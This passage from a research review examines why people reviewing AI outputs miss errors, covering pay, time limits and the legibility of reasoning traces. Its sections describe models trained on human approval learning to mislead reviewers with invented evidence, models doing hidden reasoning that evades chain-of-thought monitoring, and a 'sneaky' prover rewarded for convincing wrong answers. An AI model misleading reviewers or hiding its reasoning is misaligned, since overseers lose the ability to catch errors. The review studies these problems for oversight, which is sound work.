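The differences are coefficients from statistical models, not percentage points. An interval that includes zero means no clear effect. If the coefficients are log odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high at one cent as at 50 cents.

The highlighted path clearly helped only in the hard mazes, where it saved the most work. Written directions did no better than giving no explanation at all. A hospital that asks a model to explain its dosing argument should therefore expect little if checking the explanation takes as long as checking the argument. (Making people think before they see the AI's answer also reduces overreliance, perhaps because it makes going along with the AI less effortless.)

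In a small third experiment, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. But the experimenters could color the path only because they already knew where the AI had gone wrong, which nobody knows yet in a real review.

The pay experiment is the most direct evidence that some reviewers choose not to check. Raising the pay reduced overreliance without changing the mazes, the explanations or people's abilities, so at one cent some people must have been accepting wrong answers that they could have caught. In the same experiment, though, the highlighted path reduced overreliance by 2.47, compared with 0.93 for the fiftyfold increase in pay. The two figures come from separate models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an unwilling reviewer may respond more to an easier check than to a bigger bonus.

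The fifth experiment measured how much people valued the explanations, using cognitive effort discounting, a method that measures how much money people will give up to avoid mental work. Each of 76 people chose five times between a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and a maze with the answer and an explanation, for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits. It rose when the person turned it down and fell when they took it, which moved it toward the amount at which they had no preference between the two mazes. For someone who ended at 70, the explanation was worth 30 credits.

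People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones (interval 5.2 to 28.7). They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions (interval 9.5 to 27.8), which comes to just under two cents a maze. So people will pay to avoid mental work even on a task they can do. But they may have paid partly to save time, because a highlighted path also lets them finish the maze sooner.

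Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes partly because they require no special knowledge. This makes mazes good for studying whether people are willing to check, but nearly useless for studying reasoning that a person can't follow. Anyone can see that a line through a wall is wrong, but a reviewer has to know how the body clears the drug to see what is wrong with the trial on page six. Highlighting the sentence would show the administrator where to look but not what the problem is. The explanations in the study were also better than real ones because the path always revealed the mistake, while a language model's explanation may leave out the faulty step. The participants had only a bonus to lose.

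### Why better AI makes careful reviewers more expensive

A bonus for correct outputs rewards checking only when the AI is wrong, which happens less often as the AI improves. The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. The two Wharton professors call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In response, a company may rationally limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

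Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, the AI's output is wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer who makes effort *e* catches and corrects an error with probability *q*(*e*), and the effort costs the reviewer *c*(*e*). The employer can't see the effort, so it pays R for every output that turns out to be correct. The reviewer's expected gain is

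R[1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e),

and the reviewer adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens when

R p q′(e) = c′(e).

The reward for effort is R multiplied by *p*, because a reviewer who approves everything already earns R on every output the AI gets right. When *p* is small, the AI gets nearly every output right.

In the simplest case, *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, so the reviewer chooses *e* = R*p*. An employer who wants reviewers to catch 80% of errors must then pay R = 0.8/*p*:

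| AI error rate | Pay per correct output | Cost of the reviewer's effort per output | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Pay per error caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8 | 0.32 | 80 | 98 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.32 | 8 | 9,980 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.32 | 0.8 | about 1,000,000 |

The reviewer works equally hard in every row, but each tenfold improvement in the AI multiplies the pay by ten and the pay per caught error by a hundred. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because an output the employer picks at random will usually be right too.

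More elaborate pay schemes might slow the increase in pay. Yin and colleagues show that if pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Across all schemes based only on accuracy, their minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/*p* if the reviewer is indifferent to risk. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the first minimum rises a hundredfold and the second only threefold. Both rise without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

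The result also depends on pay never being negative. In the last row of the table, an employer could get the same effort by paying 0.48 for each correct output and fining the reviewer about 800 for each wrong one. On average, this would just compensate the reviewer for the effort. But one fine would cancel the pay for more than 1,600 reviews, and few people would accept that contract.

The model also assumes that a reviewer who makes a full effort catches every error, so it accounts only for willingness to check. If full effort caught only half the errors, the employer would have to pay twice as much to get the same effort and would still catch only 40% of errors. Bonuses are a particularly bad way to spend money on reviewers who can't follow the material.

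Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. In the simple case, if 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is 16, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.8. The expected bonus is 0.64 per output, however reliable the AI is. Making the planted errors costs extra, and reviewers must not be able to recognize them without checking. Reusing the AI's past mistakes makes the planted errors harder to recognize, because they look like the AI's other errors.

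Before using the proposal, a hospital would have to change it to reward correct approvals too. Reviewers in the model have to supply the right answer, but a hospital reviewer may only approve or reject, so someone who rejected everything would collect every bonus. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations that assume reviewers respond to pay as the model predicts.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, which is some evidence that reviewers check less when an AI seems reliable. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, so they didn't quite behave like the calculating reviewers in the contracting model. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases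 where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. This avoids paying people to watch for very rare errors, but it depends on the AI being uncertain when it is wrong.

### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

Reviewers respond to the error rate they think the AI has, which may differ from the true one. In the simple case above, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does puts in a tenth of the effort, just as if the employer had cut the bonus by 90%.

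The experiment in which Lijo gave an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a false error rate fits this prediction, though Lijo warns that it shows nothing directly about people. Under the reviewer's instructions, each figure it looked up counted as three minutes and each error it missed counted as 600. Checking all nine figures in a brief therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The true rate was 30%, but Lijo told the reviewer it was 3%. At 3%, checking nothing would lose an average of 18 minutes per brief to missed errors, so it looked better than a full check.

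With the false rate, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, whereas it always looked something up when it had the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses from missed errors.

The reviewer was able to correct wrong figures. It did so all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed one, and all 16 misses came from reviews that never looked at such a line. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified only reduced the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure from 22.5% to 17.5%. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

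The instructions stated the costs, so the model was largely doing arithmetic. Human reviewers seldom have such numbers and probably judge an AI's reliability from experience. If a hospital's reviewers underestimate the AI's error rate, telling them the measured rate for that kind of output is much cheaper than paying a bonus, so it is worth trying first. A specific number may also work better than a general warning, though this experiment is weak evidence for that.

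### Raise the pay and hold the time fixed

A hospital can find out whether its reviewers choose not to check by randomly assigning them either normal pay or a large bonus for each correct verdict, then seeing whether the bonus group catches more planted errors. Everyone should spend the same time on each argument, so that any improvement comes from extra care rather than extra time. Reviewers should also be rested, because fatigue from a day of approvals can look like unwillingness.

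Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran an experiment close to this one. They gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly set to answer some of the puzzles wrong. One group got no bonus. The other earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

| Result | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
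| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Willingness was part of the problem, since people rejected wrong answers twice as often when they had a reason to. But even with the bonus and feedback, they got about 36% of puzzles wrong without a chatbot, which looks more like a limit of ability. Their error rate rose another 19 percentage points when a faulty chatbot was available, and presumably many of those extra errors were on puzzles they could have solved themselves.

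The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the bonus, because Shaw and Nave did not hold time constant and also gave people feedback. The feedback taught people that the chatbot made mistakes, which could have made them more careful even without a bonus. A hospital should therefore withhold feedback until its own test is over.

The effect of a bonus also depends on what it rewards. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories with advice from an AI, with five minutes for 30 photographs. The maximum payout was the same for everyone. The first group earned 6p for each correct answer. The second earned 3p, plus another 3p if they had chosen to work out the answer themselves. The third earned 3p, plus another 6p if they had worked out the answer themselves on a photograph where the AI had low confidence.

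| | Paid for correct answers only | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people are better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses got people to try far more often, but overall accuracy barely changed. Some people who could earn a bonus on every photograph chose to answer for themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway. Several admitted that they did this for the money. The targeted bonus did help on the photographs where human judgment was most useful, though this gain barely shows in the overall figure. A hospital should therefore pay for correct verdicts rather than visible effort, such as opening citations, and should report results separately for arguments that contain an error. It should also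 set a time for each argument. People had five minutes for all the photographs, so extra care over one left less time for the rest, and those with the targeted bonus finished fewer.

Reviewers also need a way to say they can't judge an argument. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers when advice was available. They were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people without access to AI. If the hospital requires a verdict, a reviewer who can't follow the argument will guess, and a guess that happens to reject a faulty argument will count as a caught error.

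To detect a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, the hospital needs about 170 planted errors at each level of pay, and more if a few reviewers see most of them. If reviewers do catch more with the bonus, some of them could have done the check without it and chose not to. The hospital can then keep the bonus or, as the maze results suggest, spend the money on making the check easier.

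If the bonus has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. The bonus may have been too small, or trying harder may not help with the task. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on online workers in which performance pay improved quality only on tasks where more effort leads to better work. If a large bonus changes nothing and the reviewers worked throughout the time allowed, they probably either needed more time or couldn't follow the argument.

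## Find out whether more time would help

If a large bonus changes nothing, the hospital could give its reviewers thirty minutes for each argument instead of ten. This is easy to arrange but expensive, because it triples the review hours. Existing experiments offer some guidance, but very few changed only the time. Some changed the outputs and kept the time the same. In others, people got extra time only because they had to wait for the AI's suggestion, which also gave them a chance to form their own view.

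### Three minutes for a fifteen-minute read

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) makes it more correct or only more convincing. They used two small models, both far weaker than current ones. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They trained each model to score well with an automatic stand-in for human reviewers, then had people judge its outputs from before and after the training.

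Two stand-ins were used for the passages. The task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on the same kind of question, and the general one imitated the preferences of users on a chatbot comparison site. The stand-in used for programs approved any program that passed the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was right. They earned $3 for a correct choice and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

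| Training | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, task-specific stand-in | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general stand-in | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs became hardly more correct, but reviewers approved more of them. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on the true answers instead, the false positive rate rose much less.

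Reviewers used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training. On the programs, they averaged 540 of a possible 600 seconds before training and 558 after, and wrote slightly more tests after training. Wen and colleagues conclude that people tried at least as hard after training. That seems fair for the programs, but everyone reached the three-minute limit on the passages, so those times would have matched however hard people tried.

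Because the time limit never changed, the experiment shows that the outputs became harder to judge in the time allowed, but not that reviewers would have failed with more time. Two explanations fit the results for programs equally well, if we assume that reviewers with unlimited time would have caught every wrong program from the untrained model. Training the model may have slowed reviewers down, so that they needed about 14 minutes instead of 8 to catch 63% of wrong programs. They would then catch 99% in an hour. Or training may have left their pace unchanged but lowered the most they could ever catch to 74%, so an hour would get them no further than that.

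Reviewers were short of time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. An ordinary reader needs more than fifteen minutes for that. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key, so people could evidently answer these questions given enough time, at least when no model was arguing for the wrong answer. But a shortage of time can't fully explain the reviewers' mistakes. Random guessing would have led them to approve half of the wrong answers, and they approved 65% or 70%, so the arguments must have pulled them toward the wrong answer. Some of the arguments contained invented evidence, which a reviewer with time to read the whole passage might have noticed.

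Extra time might have helped less with the programs. After training, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so reviewers relied on tests instead of following the logic. Some wrong programs passed all of a reviewer's three to five tests, and another ten minutes of similar tests would probably not have exposed them.

Later work has weakened the paper's claim about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each story so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The stand-in reviewer never saw the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

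Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults for the general stand-in, switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering. Its accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model and the prompt to reason, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older model, the original prompt or both. In the programming task, training truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

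They did not repeat the human review. The false positive rates are still a fair record of how people judged those outputs within three or ten minutes, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces outputs like these.

### Longer answers take longer to read

Reviewers also spend more time when there is more to read, but then both the time and the material have changed. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge a chatbot's answers to 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words. The experimenters made seven of them wrong by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning as it was. The professionals recognised an estimated 25% of the short wrong answers, 54% of the medium ones and 31% of the long ones.

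People didn't do best on the long answers, as they should have if reading time were all that mattered. But Friedman and colleagues point out that reading time increased with length, so they can't say whether the amount of text, the time spent on it or fatigue made the difference. A bigger problem is that there were only seven wrong answers, two or three in each of the three length groups, so one unusually obvious mistake among the medium answers could produce the pattern. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 36% to 71% for the medium answers and 17% to 49% for the long ones.

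People can also spend longer on an explanation without judging it any better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people responded much more slowly when the AI's explanation was extremely persuasive, but they were no more accurate. Explanations made them follow the AI more often, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. They may have spent the extra time absorbing the argument instead of checking it.

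Raising the time limit does not guarantee longer reviews either. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, individual reviews with the same explanation format took from 12 seconds to 19 minutes. A hospital that wants longer reviews therefore has to set a minimum time as well as a maximum.

### Thirty seconds before the answer, or after it

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, came closer to separating the effect of time from the effect of thinking. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but it misidentified the ingredient to replace in a quarter of cases.

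In the simpler designs, the suggestion appeared immediately. One of the other designs made people wait 30 seconds for it, with a message that the AI was processing the image. Another had people answer first, then let them change their answer after seeing the suggestion. A third showed the suggestion only if people clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues call these three methods cognitive forcing, because they are meant to make people think before accepting an AI's answer.

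| When the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient to replace | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Wait, first answer or button, combined | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | n/a |

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but the experiment was too small to show that half a minute of waiting works as well as having to commit to an answer first. Each design had only about 130 judgments of wrong suggestions, so a gap of 15 percentage points between waiting and answering first could easily have gone undetected.

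The forcing designs did not improve accuracy over all the questions, and when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than those who had no AI. People tended to catch the most errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit also depended partly on people's willingness to think hard. When the AI was wrong, the share who got the whole replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance.

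The 30-second wait added time, but it also kept the AI's answer off the screen while people looked at the meal. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own guess during the wait and then compare it with the AI's answer. To test time alone, an experimenter would show the answer immediately and keep people on the page.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more time reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In the first experiment, 47 online workers practised predicting whether students would pass a class, then made more predictions with an AI's prediction in view. Each case stayed on the screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the experimenters had reversed a correct AI prediction.

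People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI on about 10% of the remaining cases regardless of how long they had, so extra time didn't just make them more contrary. This is the clearest evidence that time alone can help, although with so few people the true gain from the extra 15 seconds could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

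The second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. It used the AI's own mistakes instead of reversed predictions. One group got 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 when it had high confidence, which is the best way to divide a fixed amount of time if more time helps only on the uncertain cases. Another group had the same schedule and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

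| Group | Time for each low-confidence case | Correct when the AI had low confidence and was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 17.5 seconds on average | 36.2% |
| More time when confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| More time, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |

Increasing the time from 17.5 to 25 seconds raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Removing the AI's prediction raised it by 24 points with the time unchanged. People without the AI knew enough and had enough time to get most of these cases right, so a lack of knowledge or time can't have been the main obstacle for those who saw the wrong prediction. Showing the AI's confidence seems to have helped, but Rastogi and colleagues tested it only with the longer time, so it might have worked just as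 well without the extra seconds. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group.

The two experiments disagree partly because the second compared a narrower range of times. The reversed predictions were probably also easier to catch than the AI's own mistakes. The AI had originally got those cases right using the same facts people saw, so those facts pointed clearly to the right answer. The AI's own mistakes will more often be in cases where the facts mislead people too.

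As a side effect, the 10-or-25-second schedule made people agree less often with the AI when it was confident (84% of the time, compared with 88% in the group with equal times). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that getting more time only on the doubtful cases made the AI seem worse than it was. If the hospital gives some arguments longer reviews, it should tell reviewers why.

### Ten minutes or thirty

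These experiments lasted seconds per case, so they are weak evidence about a nine-page argument. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) used times much closer to the hospital's in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 people to act as members of a city council and decide whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. People had seven documents of varying reliability, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. Some could use a chatbot that had all the documents, and the experimenters varied when they could use it. The essays earned points for valid arguments and for using and evaluating the documents, and lost points for faults such as fabrication.

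| When people could use the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Tripling the time roughly doubled or tripled the scores of people who started on their own, but did much less for people who started with the chatbot. Those who had the chatbot for only the first ten of thirty minutes still gained little, although they worked alone for twenty minutes, as long as those who got it at the end. With more time, people who started alone added about two arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who started with it added almost none. The groups did not differ significantly at thirty minutes, but they clearly differed in how much they gained from the extra time.

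More time had a smaller effect on understanding than on the essays. Scores on true-or-false questions about the documents rose from about 51% with ten minutes to 57% with thirty, and the timing of the chatbot made no clear difference.

Writing an essay differs from reviewing one. Nobody had to find a mistake, and the experimenters never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document in testing. Still, the result suggests an easy change. Before the administrator reads the model's argument, the hospital could give them the question and the cited trial and ask for a short note on whether the trial applies to patients with weak kidneys. If the same pattern holds for reviews, ten minutes spent this way would help more than ten extra minutes with the argument.

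### Where more minutes are likely to help

More time should help most when reviewers would recognise an error but run out of time before they reach it. Examples include long documents and routine work such as comparing figures with their sources. The same seems to apply to experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The experts had to hurry on half the images each time, and this time pressure made their estimates worse when they worked without the AI.

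After bad advice from the AI, the experts replaced their own correct estimate with a wrong one about 7% of the time. Hurrying did not make this more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI's number. More experienced experts relied on it less. A hospital that counted only wrong verdicts would have missed the harm from rushing, so it should also measure the size of mistakes where that matters.

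Extra time probably stops helping sooner when the reviewer needs a fact that isn't in the document, or when the work is too tangled to follow. The administrator can't learn how the body clears the drug by rereading page six, but might need only five minutes to look it up, if the hospital allows it and the administrator thinks to ask. Zhi and colleagues told people not to use outside tools, and Wen and colleagues' reviewers had only the passage to consult. Experiments like these may therefore understate how much extra time can help a reviewer who has access to a library or a colleague.

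The hospital can test its own reviews by planting errors on randomly chosen pages and randomly assigning reviewers ten or thirty minutes. It should keep everyone for the full time and record which page they have reached at ten minutes. Suppose the ten-minute group catches half of the errors on the first three pages and a tenth of those on the last three, while the thirty-minute group catches half throughout. The ten-minute group then missed more of the later errors because it ran out of time, and longer reviews would be worth paying for. The longer reviews would still miss half the errors, though, and the extra twenty minutes made no difference on the first three pages.

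## Find out whether reviewers can follow the model's reasoning, and make it easier

If the reviewers still miss half the planted errors with a large bonus and thirty minutes for each argument, then most likely they can't follow part of the argument, or they lack a fact it depends on. The hospital might then also give them the model's reasoning trace, because it contains working that the finished nine pages leave out.

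The trace may be too long and tangled for the administrator to follow. That is an internal cost of review, and clearer writing can reduce it. But a trace can read well and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer. Unfaithfulness isn't an internal cost, because the missing information isn't in the trace, so careful reading won't reveal the problem and clearer writing won't fix it.

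### Raw traces are hard work

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 online workers to rate the reasoning behind a model's answers to questions about which facts in a passage overlapped in time. Each person saw five questions with their answers and one of four kinds of reasoning. A quarter of them read raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The rest read summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations that a second model wrote afterwards, or short traces that a program built by picking out the relevant facts.

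| Average rating | Raw trace | Summary | Later explanation | Built by a program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could follow each step without confusion (higher is better) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps in the reasoning (higher is better) | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

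Each question needed only one or two facts, so a long trace added little, and readers might mind the length less on a harder problem. Readers rated how hard the reading felt but didn't have to say whether an answer was wrong, so the ratings may not reflect how many errors they would miss.

The raw traces were nevertheless the best training material for three of the four smaller models that Bhambri and colleagues tried, and the program-built traces were among the worst. A developer who chooses the traces that most improve a model may end up with ones that people struggle to read.

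In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), four participants who were looking for errors in traces said they couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself, branched off or went back to change something. This is cognitive load in the sense used earlier. If a trace considers a lower dose, drops it and returns to it four pages later, the administrator has to remember which dose the model settled on. Participants also read selectively. Some looked at the initial plan, some at the main assumptions, and one watched for repetition as a sign that the model was in trouble. They wanted shorter traces with the assumptions and turning points highlighted.

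### A clear trace can still be unfaithful

Bhambri and colleagues had people rate how well the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. The traces built by a program scored highest, at 4.86, although they didn't come from any model's reasoning. People apparently treated a good argument for an answer as a good explanation of how the model reached it.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which parts of a reasoning trace influenced the model. They had two models solve 15 grade-school maths problems and split the traces into sentences. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model write the target again. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university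 degrees answered 50 questions in which they saw a target sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the one whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they could see how the changed sentence would begin.

People chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody reached 50%. A technical background made no clear difference. People were no more accurate on questions they spent longer on, although Levy and colleagues didn't control how long anyone took. Accuracy was 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, worse than guessing, on traces from the other model, Qwen3-32B.

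We can't tell much from these results about whether people could follow the traces. On half the questions, at least half of the participants picked the same sentence, so they seem to have read the text in much the same way. That popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. In an example about a runner's weekly sprints, the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have begun its working differently. A reviewer doesn't need to know this to check whether the runner covers 540 metres a week.

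A hospital can adapt the design to measure comprehension by changing a premise and asking reviewers whether the conclusion still follows, rather than asking which sentence influenced the model. For example, it could ask whether the argument on page six would be stronger, weaker or unchanged if the trial had enrolled only people with weak kidneys. A pharmacologist can write the answer key. Reviewers should answer this question, like other comprehension questions, after giving their verdict.

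Models can also produce right answers alongside reasoning that doesn't support them. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on reasoning traces swapped between unrelated maths problems still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds, but never wrote a valid trace. The models may have done useful reasoning internally, but a reader couldn't have found it in the text.

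Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, maths problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could do this only for problems that take those students about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to base models that predict text better, so further progress will probably make written reasoning less informative.

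Whether unfaithfulness matters depends on what the reviewer must decide. The administrator needs to know whether a dosing schedule is safe, and a complete argument can establish that even if the model reached its answer some other way. People check mathematical proofs without knowing how anyone thought of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calls this "verifiability without transparency". Faithfulness matters more when the question is about the model itself, such as whether it favoured this schedule because the request hinted that the hospital wanted it. For an ordinary approval, the hospital should ask for a complete argument and treat the trace as optional.

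### How researchers score legibility

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model score each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the steps that someone with the asker's expertise would need to reach the same answer. They score only traces that lead to correct answers on hard problems, because the model may not need the trace on an easy problem, and a trace from a failed attempt may be confused only because the problem was too hard for the model.

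DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% for legibility and 98% for coverage, yet Bhambri and colleagues' readers rated its traces poorly. The two studies used different problems and different standards. Emmons and colleagues deliberately don't penalise long traces or wrong turns, which are much of what people complain about. They tested their scorer by damaging good traces, for instance by swapping in nonsense words or removing paragraphs, and the scores fell as they should. The scorer can therefore recognise gibberish and missing steps, but this is weaker evidence about whether an administrator could follow twenty pages on drug clearance.

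Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, give a weak model the first part of a stronger model's trace and see whether it can finish the problem, instead of asking for an opinion of the trace. They repeat this with longer parts, from 2% of the trace up to all of it, and average the weak model's accuracy. A trace that skips steps will score badly, because the weak model can't fill the gaps.

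The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 open models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, answering 81% of problems correctly, but its traces ranked eleventh for helping weak models. Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the four most accurate models, and its traces ranked first. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and legibility was −0.39, which looks like a trade-off, though not a strict one.

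In the same paper, Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether traces were correct, after a larger model had planted a wrong answer in some of them. This is close to the hospital's problem, except that the reviewers are machines. On maths problems, the weak models caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms when a trace came from a more legible model. On logic puzzles from law school admission tests, they raised fewer false alarms when the trace came from a more legible model, but didn't catch more errors. On graduate-level science questions, legibility made no difference once the researchers had accounted for trace length.

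They explain the science result by saying that the weak models lacked the facts. A reader can recheck arithmetic from the page but can't derive a fact of biology from it. If people are similar, clearer prose on page six won't help an administrator who doesn't know that the kidneys clear this drug. The text has to include that fact and mention that the trial's patients had healthy kidneys. The administrator then has to trust the stated fact or look it up, but looking it up is much easier than noticing that it was missing.

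Models can misjudge analyses when they stand in for human readers. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, judge analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning trace, the answer and a reference answer, but labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, all three models accepted a claim that a text-handling function caused an overflow by underestimating a string's length, although every function involved stops at the same character. Two human judges agreed moderately with each other on one model's analyses, and the jury agreed only slightly with either of them. Newer models may do better, but a hospital that wants to know whether its reviewers can follow an argument should still test some of them.

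### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

A developer can also train a model to be easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this with models from the GPT-4 family, using grade-school maths problems. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. In the main experiments, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover.

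Each round of training goes as follows.

1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions from the starting model and from earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. It learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. They instruct the prover at random to be either helpful or sneaky, and it writes several solutions to each problem.
3. In the helpful role, the prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
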